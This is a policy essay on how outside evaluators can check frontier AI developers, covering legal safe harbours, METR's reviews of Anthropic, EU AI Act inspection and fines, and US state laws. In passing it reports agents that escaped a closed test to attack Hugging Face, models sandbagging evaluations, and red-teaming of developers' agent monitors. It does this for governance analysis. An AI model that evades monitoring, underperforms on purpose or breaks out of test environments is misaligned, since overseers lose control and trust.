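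Another risk comes from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office thought that some common methods of testing AI models fall outside the section. But it granted no exemption, and other methods may still create liability, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

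These threats can lower the quality of outside testing even if no one sues. A researcher who loses an account halfway through is left with an incomplete study, and one who expects to lose it may choose a less provocative question. Professional auditors also worry that a company will sue over an honest report that hurts its share price. Brundage and colleagues think this could lead auditors to turn down the riskiest systems, where outside checks matter most.

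The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow published rules. Software companies often make such promises to security researchers. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) suggests that developers commit to no legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the rules. Brundage and colleagues would also protect researchers from losing their accounts, since a developer can stop a test by closing an account, without going to court. They would require responsible disclosure in return, and they warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

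According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the paper's proposal. At that time, Meta and Anthropic protected only traditional security research, and they kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs schemes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any organisation can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). According to SiliconANGLE (2026), adopters promise to refrain from legal action, waive some restrictive terms of service and support researchers if somebody else pursues them. The promise covers only the adopter's own systems, so a researcher testing a shop's chatbot might also need one from the developer whose model the shop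 uses.

Developers' own schemes still leave out much of what a safety evaluator would want to test. OpenAI (2026) launched a public programme in March that rewards people for reporting safety problems, such as hidden text that reliably hijacks an AI agent. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in occasional private campaigns. For its programme on biological risks, OpenAI selects the testers and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic has invited security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Researchers are safest where the developer has asked for help, so such a safe harbour still depends on the developer's permission.

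The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers that sign promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the most capable version of the model on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The promise does not cover models that count as no riskier than one already judged safe.

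Signatories also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing if evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing users' data and not using their findings to make threats. A signatory cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days unless there is an exceptional need, such as when the findings would materially increase the risk. These terms are better than METR's at OpenAI, where the company could permanently remove non-public information. But the developer sets the criteria for choosing which evaluators get this access.

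### When the test itself is weak

An evaluator with the legal right to inspect every layer could still run a bad test and clear a model that lied. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors, given full access to the hidden layers and the most data, averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on other kinds. One of the other kinds was giving a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions. On that kind, the detectors scored 0.49 and 0.47 for two of the models, Llama and Mistral, which is no better than guessing. More access sometimes made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors fitted too closely to the lies they were trained on.

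Tests of language models can also mislead if the model saw the questions in training, if it deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging), or if the company deploys a different configuration from the one it submitted. An auditor with a legal right to see training data could search it for the test questions, and one with a right to inspect the live service could compare it with the version tested. Sandbagging is harder to address through legal power, because the auditor needs a method for bringing out abilities the model is hiding, which a statute can't provide.

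An audit also needs a standard, and Brundage and colleagues found in December 2025 that standards for third-party assessment were only beginning to form. One early example, AEF-1, covers who the evaluator is, what it examined, and what limits it faced on access and publication. This helps readers judge an evaluation, but it does not set how safe a model has to be. Anthropic points out that there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. If a law required auditors to fail any model with a severe jailbreak, two competent auditors could find the same flaw in the same model and reach opposite verdicts.

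Legal force could make a weak test worse. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that people who must hit a measured target start to work on the measure instead of what it stands for. A developer has some reason to train its model to do well on a nonprofit's test, and far more reason if failing would block a release. Brundage and colleagues also worry that standards usually take years to update while AI changes within months, which is one reason for objecting that it is too early to make any standard binding. They propose keeping an audit's goals fixed and letting its methods change.

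Someone would also have to check how well the auditors do their work. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Both would be useful well before anyone agrees on a full set of standards. But a repeat audit requires the developer to grant access again, and a company that gave one evaluator access voluntarily has little reason to admit another to check the first one's work.

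## Can an evaluator without legal power still change what a developer does?

Developers often have their own reasons to act on an evaluator's findings. In March 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, METR staff and a colleague from Redwood did the same at OpenAI. METR reported new vulnerabilities both times. Neither company needed an order to take the results seriously, because no developer wants agents that can evade its monitoring.

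Developers have also revised documents while evaluators were reviewing them. In early 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It read a version dated February 11, then a revised version received on March 3, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision (METR, 2026).

Developers sometimes voluntarily take steps that are harder than making an edit. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that, after the summer's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's periodic risk reports, but he changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report* because the company was revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

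The best argument that evaluators can have influence without legal power is that an invited evaluator may learn more than an inspector would. Staff who worry about the same risks can talk freely to someone they trust, whereas an inspector might see only the documents a statute names and have a lawyer present at every interview. But most of these changes in developers' behavior suited the developer or came after a public embarrassment. A company is harder to influence when it has a commercial reason to play down the finding. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 comes closest to testing whether an evaluator can influence such a company.

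### The threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

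While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, it invited METR to study the pace of its AI development, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

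METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main publishable measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but Bot Mutiny noted that METR called this judgment substantially uncertain.

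Readers could not check most of the case behind these conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They covered forecasts for future models, according to Zinner, and the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

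METR had negotiated better terms than it had a few weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the company's August report, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report. In November METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Deeper access had shown METR the material a competitor would most like to have. Anthropic's reason for the cuts may well be sincere, and releasing the material might have made the acceleration worse. But the public still had to take METR's word for much of the argument. The hidden evidence was not decisive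 even for METR, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

On the same day, METR published a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The public version of the August report described a marked speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, where the central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

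METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR showed how close the judgement had been, which nobody limited to the public version could have known, but it did not catch Anthropic in a false statement.

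### Did METR prompt Anthropic's statement?

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It is tempting to credit METR, but the dates complicate this.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 12 to October 29 | METR staff work at Anthropic |
| October 26 | Anthropic files its prospectus, stating that it has not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
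| November 2 | In an amended prospectus, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admits that it has in the past failed to spot a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 5 | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
| November 9 | In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic says it does not consider that this model meets the threshold, but that the judgment is uncertain |
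| November 10 | In a second amendment, Anthropic says it has met the threshold, on the basis of its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models |

Anthropic began changing its position three days before METR published anything, so publicity cannot explain the first step. METR may still have influenced Anthropic in private. Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, so its staff must have read a draft before November 5, quite possibly while its lawyers were amending the prospectus.

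The second step came after publication. By then outsiders could compare METR's report with the prospectus, and some did. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. (She works for METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.)

However, Anthropic had reasons to make the statement even if METR had never visited. The data came from Anthropic. American securities law lets investors sue over a materially misleading prospectus, which gives a company's lawyers a strong incentive to correct one before the shares go on sale. Anthropic also based its decision on expectations rather than on observations of current models, whereas the measurement METR was able to publish concerned past progress.

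Anthropic has not explained what prompted the change. It did not immediately comment to the Associated Press on METR's report, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision. Better evidence may come from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which normally publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after an offering takes effect. Those letters could show whether the regulator asked about the threshold. METR probably affected the wording and perhaps the timing, but no public evidence yet shows that Anthropic would have stayed silent without it.

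The decision's practical effect is also unclear. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy includes plans for this stage, such as recording all critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. Some of that would be expensive and useful. But Anthropic describes the policy as "a voluntary framework", and it issued three new versions between late April and early July 2026.

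### Who else can apply pressure

An evaluator that cannot punish a developer can still inform people who can harm the developer in other ways, though each of them responds to only some kinds of findings.

Public pressure works best when the finding is easy to understand and the developer can easily fix the problem. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take vested shares from departing employees who refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms within days. Raising an outcry over a small numerical difference, such as that between "less than two" and 1.97, is much harder.

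Publicity can also prompt someone with legal power to act, as it did when outside engineers' road tests led regulators to investigate Volkswagen. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident in September. After the November assessment, Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

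Investors have a legal claim against a company if its prospectus misleads them, so a vague reassurance can cost the company money if an evaluator's finding contradicts it. The claim is for the misleading statement, not the danger itself. Anthropic warned in its filing that it might lose sight of parts of its own research as AI took over more of the work, and because it had disclosed this, it could carry on. Shareholders who want a change of course may also lack the votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of share. And many investors buy the shares because they hope for rapid progress.

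An evaluator can influence a developer through the developer's customers. A bank that uses an AI agent can switch to a competitor if an evaluator finds that the agent might leak the bank's data or delete its records. But the bank has little reason to pay more to reduce the chance that an unreleased model escapes from the developer's laboratory, since most of the harm would fall on other people. Governments also buy AI, and they are supposed to consider the harm to those people. They could refuse to buy from any developer that keeps evaluators out, if they are willing to go without the best model.

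An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to listen to evaluators, and it can charge a careless developer more. This only works if the developer needs insurance. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's account, so it could pay for most accidents itself. A catastrophe could bankrupt any private insurer, so insurers have no reason to charge for the part of the loss they could never pay. Insurers probably have more influence over the smaller companies that build products on top of the models.

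A developer's employees can put pressure on it because its best researchers are hard to replace, and they can see things an evaluator cannot. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, though the Pentagon found other contractors. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days. But an evaluator can count on this pressure only if employees agree with its finding and will risk their jobs and shares over it.

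A developer could also sign a contract promising not to release a model until an evaluator approves its safeguards. If the developer broke the promise, the evaluator could sue but would struggle to show that it had lost money. Writing a large penalty into the contract would probably not help, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty far larger than the likely loss. The two sides could also agree to drop the condition, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back might well consent. Funding alone would not remove that temptation, even for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

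Such a promise is much stronger when the other party has a lot of money at stake. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any OpenAI declaration that it had built artificial general intelligence. Microsoft had a strong reason to insist on the panel because the declaration would have affected its commercial rights. A lender or large customer that cared enough about safety could insist on a safety evaluation in the same way.

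### How developers kept earlier promises

Researchers have scored companies on two sets of voluntary commitments made before evaluators had much access. One set is the eight commitments that seven companies agreed with the White House in 2023 and nine more signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies against its own rubric, based on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the study probably understates how well some companies behaved. It does show that outsiders often had no way to tell whether companies were keeping their commitments.

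At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The grades measure only the quality of the written promises, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework.

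Both studies are out of date, because companies have since rewritten many of these documents. The best-known delays are also in the past. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks before it published a model card, a short document on the model's abilities and risks. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's company xAI missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework. It released Grok 4 in July but didn't publish the model card until August.

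Critics complained loudly in each case, and Google and xAI did eventually publish, so the complaints had some effect. But the documents came out when people were already using the models, too late for anyone to use them to argue against release. Reporting has improved since then, though it is hard to say how much concern for reputation contributed, because some laws began to require similar documents over the same period.

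### What a developer will do alone

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators and called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI. Anthropic went ahead with the evaluators on its own. It says it brought in SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR, and opened talks with Hugging Face. But it would not slow down alone. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic says that anything beyond the evaluators has to apply across the industry, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research.

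Anthropic thus accepted evaluators on its own but made a slowdown depend on its competitors, although its stated worries were the same in both cases. Evaluators take up some of its staff's time and cause it some embarrassment, but they may help it win trust. A slowdown would give rivals a lead that Anthropic might never close. Concern for its reputation is probably enough to make a developer admit evaluators, correct a misleading sentence or repair a faulty safeguard, at least where outsiders can see whether it has done so. It is much less likely to make a developer hold back a valuable model while others release theirs. Anthropic's policy reflects this difference by including more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit" to following unilaterally.

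Rival developers could in principle agree to slow down together and ask evaluators to check that everyone complied. Each would need to trust the checks on the others, and Cotra doubts that the field is ready for this. Companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and evaluators have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control.

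## What can the European Commission inspect and punish?

Before August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, relied on developers' voluntary cooperation, much as UK AISI did. OpenAI volunteered access to a new model, while Anthropic faced pressure to open its Mythos model to EU institutions. A Commission spokesperson told reporters that once the enforcement powers started in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

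The Commission has held those powers since August 2, under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. They apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. A developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 55, developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

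Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these duties, which it does through its AI Office. The duties took effect in August 2025 and the enforcement powers in August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The EU has since amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2, 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It did not postpone enforcement against model developers. The Commission's consolidated text labels the passages the Omnibus changed, and the articles on inspecting models, requesting measures and fining developers have no such labels.

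### From a request to a fine

The AI Office prefers to start informally. The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough.

The Commission's first formal power is to request documents or other information under Article 91. It must state why it wants the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A developer's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible if the reply is misleading.

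Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do this to check compliance if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or other means, including source code.

The Commission set out what this could involve in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), procedural rules it adopted in July. It can ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the inspectors do. On paper this is close to white-box access, though only to the model the Commission has chosen to evaluate.

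The Commission can then request corrective measures under Article 93. It may ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article does not attach that condition to withdrawal, a harsher measure, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. If the developer breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case.

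If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, the July rules allow the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. A developer might challenge this in court, because Articles 91 to 93 do not give the Commission this power and implementing rules are not supposed to add to the law they implement.

Finally, Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, and the €15 million figure matters only for companies with less than €500 million. (Whether such sums would deter the largest developers is another matter.) The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways:

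- It broke the relevant rules of the Act.
- It ignored a request for information, or gave a false, incomplete or misleading answer.
- It failed to carry out a measure the Commission had requested.
- It did not give access to a model for an evaluation.

The Commission could therefore fine a developer for obstructing an inspection even if the model was harmless. UK AISI had no comparable power when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

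None of the articles lets inspectors visit a developer's offices unannounced, though Brundage and colleagues thought such visits necessary for their highest level of assurance. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview staff, but neither these articles nor the July rules mention interviews.

### What the developer can do about it

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer receives the documents cited in the findings, with other parties' secrets removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts may read nearly the whole file for the developer, but they may not share its contents with their client. Article 94 adds general guarantees from EU product law, such as the right to be given reasons for a decision.

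The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, even a request for documents, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years in total. The developer can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### How an appointment changes the expert's position

The AI Office probably cannot do all this work alone. Pisonero Hernández reported before the powers took effect that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Fortune reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. The table compares what the METR and Redwood investigators could do at OpenAI with what they could do if the Commission appointed them, assuming the Act covers the model concerned.

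| | Invited by OpenAI | Appointed by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, fixed by agreement with OpenAI | The Commission decides, within the purposes of Article 92 |
| Access to the main model | None | Whatever the Commission's decision specifies, possibly including the weights |
| Time and capacity | OpenAI arranged the visits and set the usage limits | The Commission sets the deadline and can specify a minimum speed and capacity |
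| If the developer refuses | The investigators could describe the gap in their report | The Commission can fine the developer |
| Publication | The investigators published, but OpenAI could remove non-public information | The experts must protect confidential information, and the Commission controls its disclosure |
| Effect of a finding | OpenAI could respond as it liked | The Commission can base a corrective measure or a fine on it |

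Appointment would not make the experts more competent or give them any power of their own, and the Commission could take no action on their report. They might also be able to tell the public less than Wijk and colleagues did, since Wijk and colleagues had negotiated the right to publish. An appointment is therefore more useful for punishing a developer than for informing the public, unless the Commission chooses to publish.

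METR might also have trouble qualifying. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared staff or resources and any contracts with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR's agreements with developers and its free model access would not automatically bar it, but the evaluators who know the companies best are likely to have the most ties for the Commission to consider. The developer can object to an expert, though it has no veto.

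The Commission can recruit experts through a public call or a procurement procedure. It can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

### The scientific panel's alerts

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts on June 1 for two years, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of them work in academia.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. According to the Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), it also needs the support of a simple majority of the members, or at least 31 of the 60.

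The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers in response to the alert, according to the Future of Life Institute. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer if at least a third of the panel's members agree, as the institute explains in *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

An alert is probably the best route for an outside evaluator with an alarming result, if it can persuade the panel. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes two other routes, a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with developers and a channel for companies that build products on a developer's model. There is also a public complaint tool for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. None of these three clearly suits an evaluator that has tested an unreleased model. Such an evaluator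 could write to the AI Office, but the two-week deadline would not apply.

### What the code of practice adds

The Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. Signatories to the safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice promise to have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test these models. They separately promise to give evaluators free access for research once a model is on the market.

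A developer can skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations can do this work and the developer is the first to judge who is qualified. The AI Office has held a workshop on this problem and published a report on *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

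Breaking a promise in the code is not in itself one of the four grounds for a fine, so the Commission would have to show that the developer had also broken the Act, for example by evaluating its model inadequately. However, the Future of Life Institute notes that the Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code, and Article 101 requires it to take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

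Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta did not, according to Euronews (2026). Meta has the same duties under Article 55 as its rivals, but must show that it complies by other adequate means. It has made no promise under the code to bring in external evaluators. If it relied entirely on its own tests, the Commission would have to judge, without the code as an agreed standard, whether those tests were good enough.

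### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, 2026, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

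OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' attacks on other organisations before the public learned of them, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Representative Casar's office had also found OpenAI's answers insufficient but could only complain, whereas the AI Office can seek a fine if a reply is misleading.

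On October 14 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the requests sent so far dealt with security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies. The Commission is thus already formally questioning developers about their use of outside evaluators, even though the Act does not require them to use any.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

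Opening proceedings would matter mainly as the formal first step towards a fine, because the Commission can request information and inspect models without it. As of December 6, the Commission had announced no fine against any developer under Article 101.

Timing would complicate a fine for the Hugging Face attack itself. The attack took place in July, when OpenAI already had duties under the Act but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The attack falls within the five-year limit, but OpenAI could argue that the EU may not punish conduct that predates the penalty. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found a failure that continued after August 2, such as an inadequate risk assessment that OpenAI had not corrected.

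### Does the Act cover unreleased models?

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. If the Act does not cover such a model, the Commission may have no right to inspect it or to fine OpenAI over how it tested the model.

OpenAI has a good argument from the Act's text that the duties to evaluate a model, secure it and report incidents begin only when the developer first supplies it in the EU. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before that point. Zhang Ying's Huxiu article *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) adds that the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers have raised the same objection to the current inquiries.

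Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models even if the developer never releases them to the public. Article 55 supports this reading because it covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The notification rule also supports it. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training, and it would be strange to require this notice if the Act didn't cover the model until its release. The counterargument is that Parliament may have wanted only an early warning, and that Article 55 applies only to models that meet the Act's definition.

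The Act may cover some models that developers use only internally. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a developer's own model as on the market once the developer builds it into a product sold there. It makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a commercial product might not qualify for this exception. A model used only in cybersecurity tests probably would, although it would be hard to call the process purely internal after the model broke into another company's systems.

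Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI's test probably does not count as such testing, even though the agents reached real systems. The Act defines it as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI meant its test to stay in a closed environment.

The Commission might avoid the dispute by focusing on the models each company sells. One of the models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, is available to customers. If it was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the Act did not apply. The Commission could also argue that the attack exposed weaknesses in how OpenAI assesses risk in general. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests that the Commission is considering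 a broad reading of the Act.

Virkkunen, the EU's tech chief, says the existing rules can deal with rogue systems (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). Herbosch is less confident, arguing that the Act required developers to report the Hugging Face incident but might not require them to report future ones (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026).

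The narrow reading fits the wording of the definition better, but the broad one better serves the law's aim of addressing loss of control. If the courts adopt the narrow reading, a developer could avoid Commission inspection of its most dangerous model by not selling it. The Commission will have to take a position if it opens proceedings over the summer's tests, and a developer that challenges a fine could ask the Court of Justice to decide.

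## Who can check and punish a developer in the United States?

No American authority has the European Commission's right to demand a developer's model and run its own tests on it. Proposals in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, would create such duties, but none has become law. The enforceable rules come from older laws that apply to every business and from laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed for the largest developers. In each of these states, the most important official is the attorney general, an elected lawyer who can sue companies on the state's behalf.

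### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share much of its wording. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Their main duties apply to developers of these models who have annual revenue above $500 million.

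Such a developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

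The state laws cover unreleased models more clearly than the AI Act does. A developer's framework must address the risks of using a model inside the company, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of those risks. But the state sees only the developer's own account of the risks the developer chose to assess.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
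| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and outside audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who checks | The developer | The developer | The developer, and an outside auditor it hires each year |
| Who sees the findings | The public sees the framework and model reports; the Office of Emergency Services gets incident reports and summaries of internal risks | The same, but a new office in the Department of Financial Services takes the place of the emergency office | The public, the state's emergency agency and the attorney general get a redacted audit report; the two authorities also get incident reports |
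| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who sues | Only the attorney general | The attorney general | Only the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

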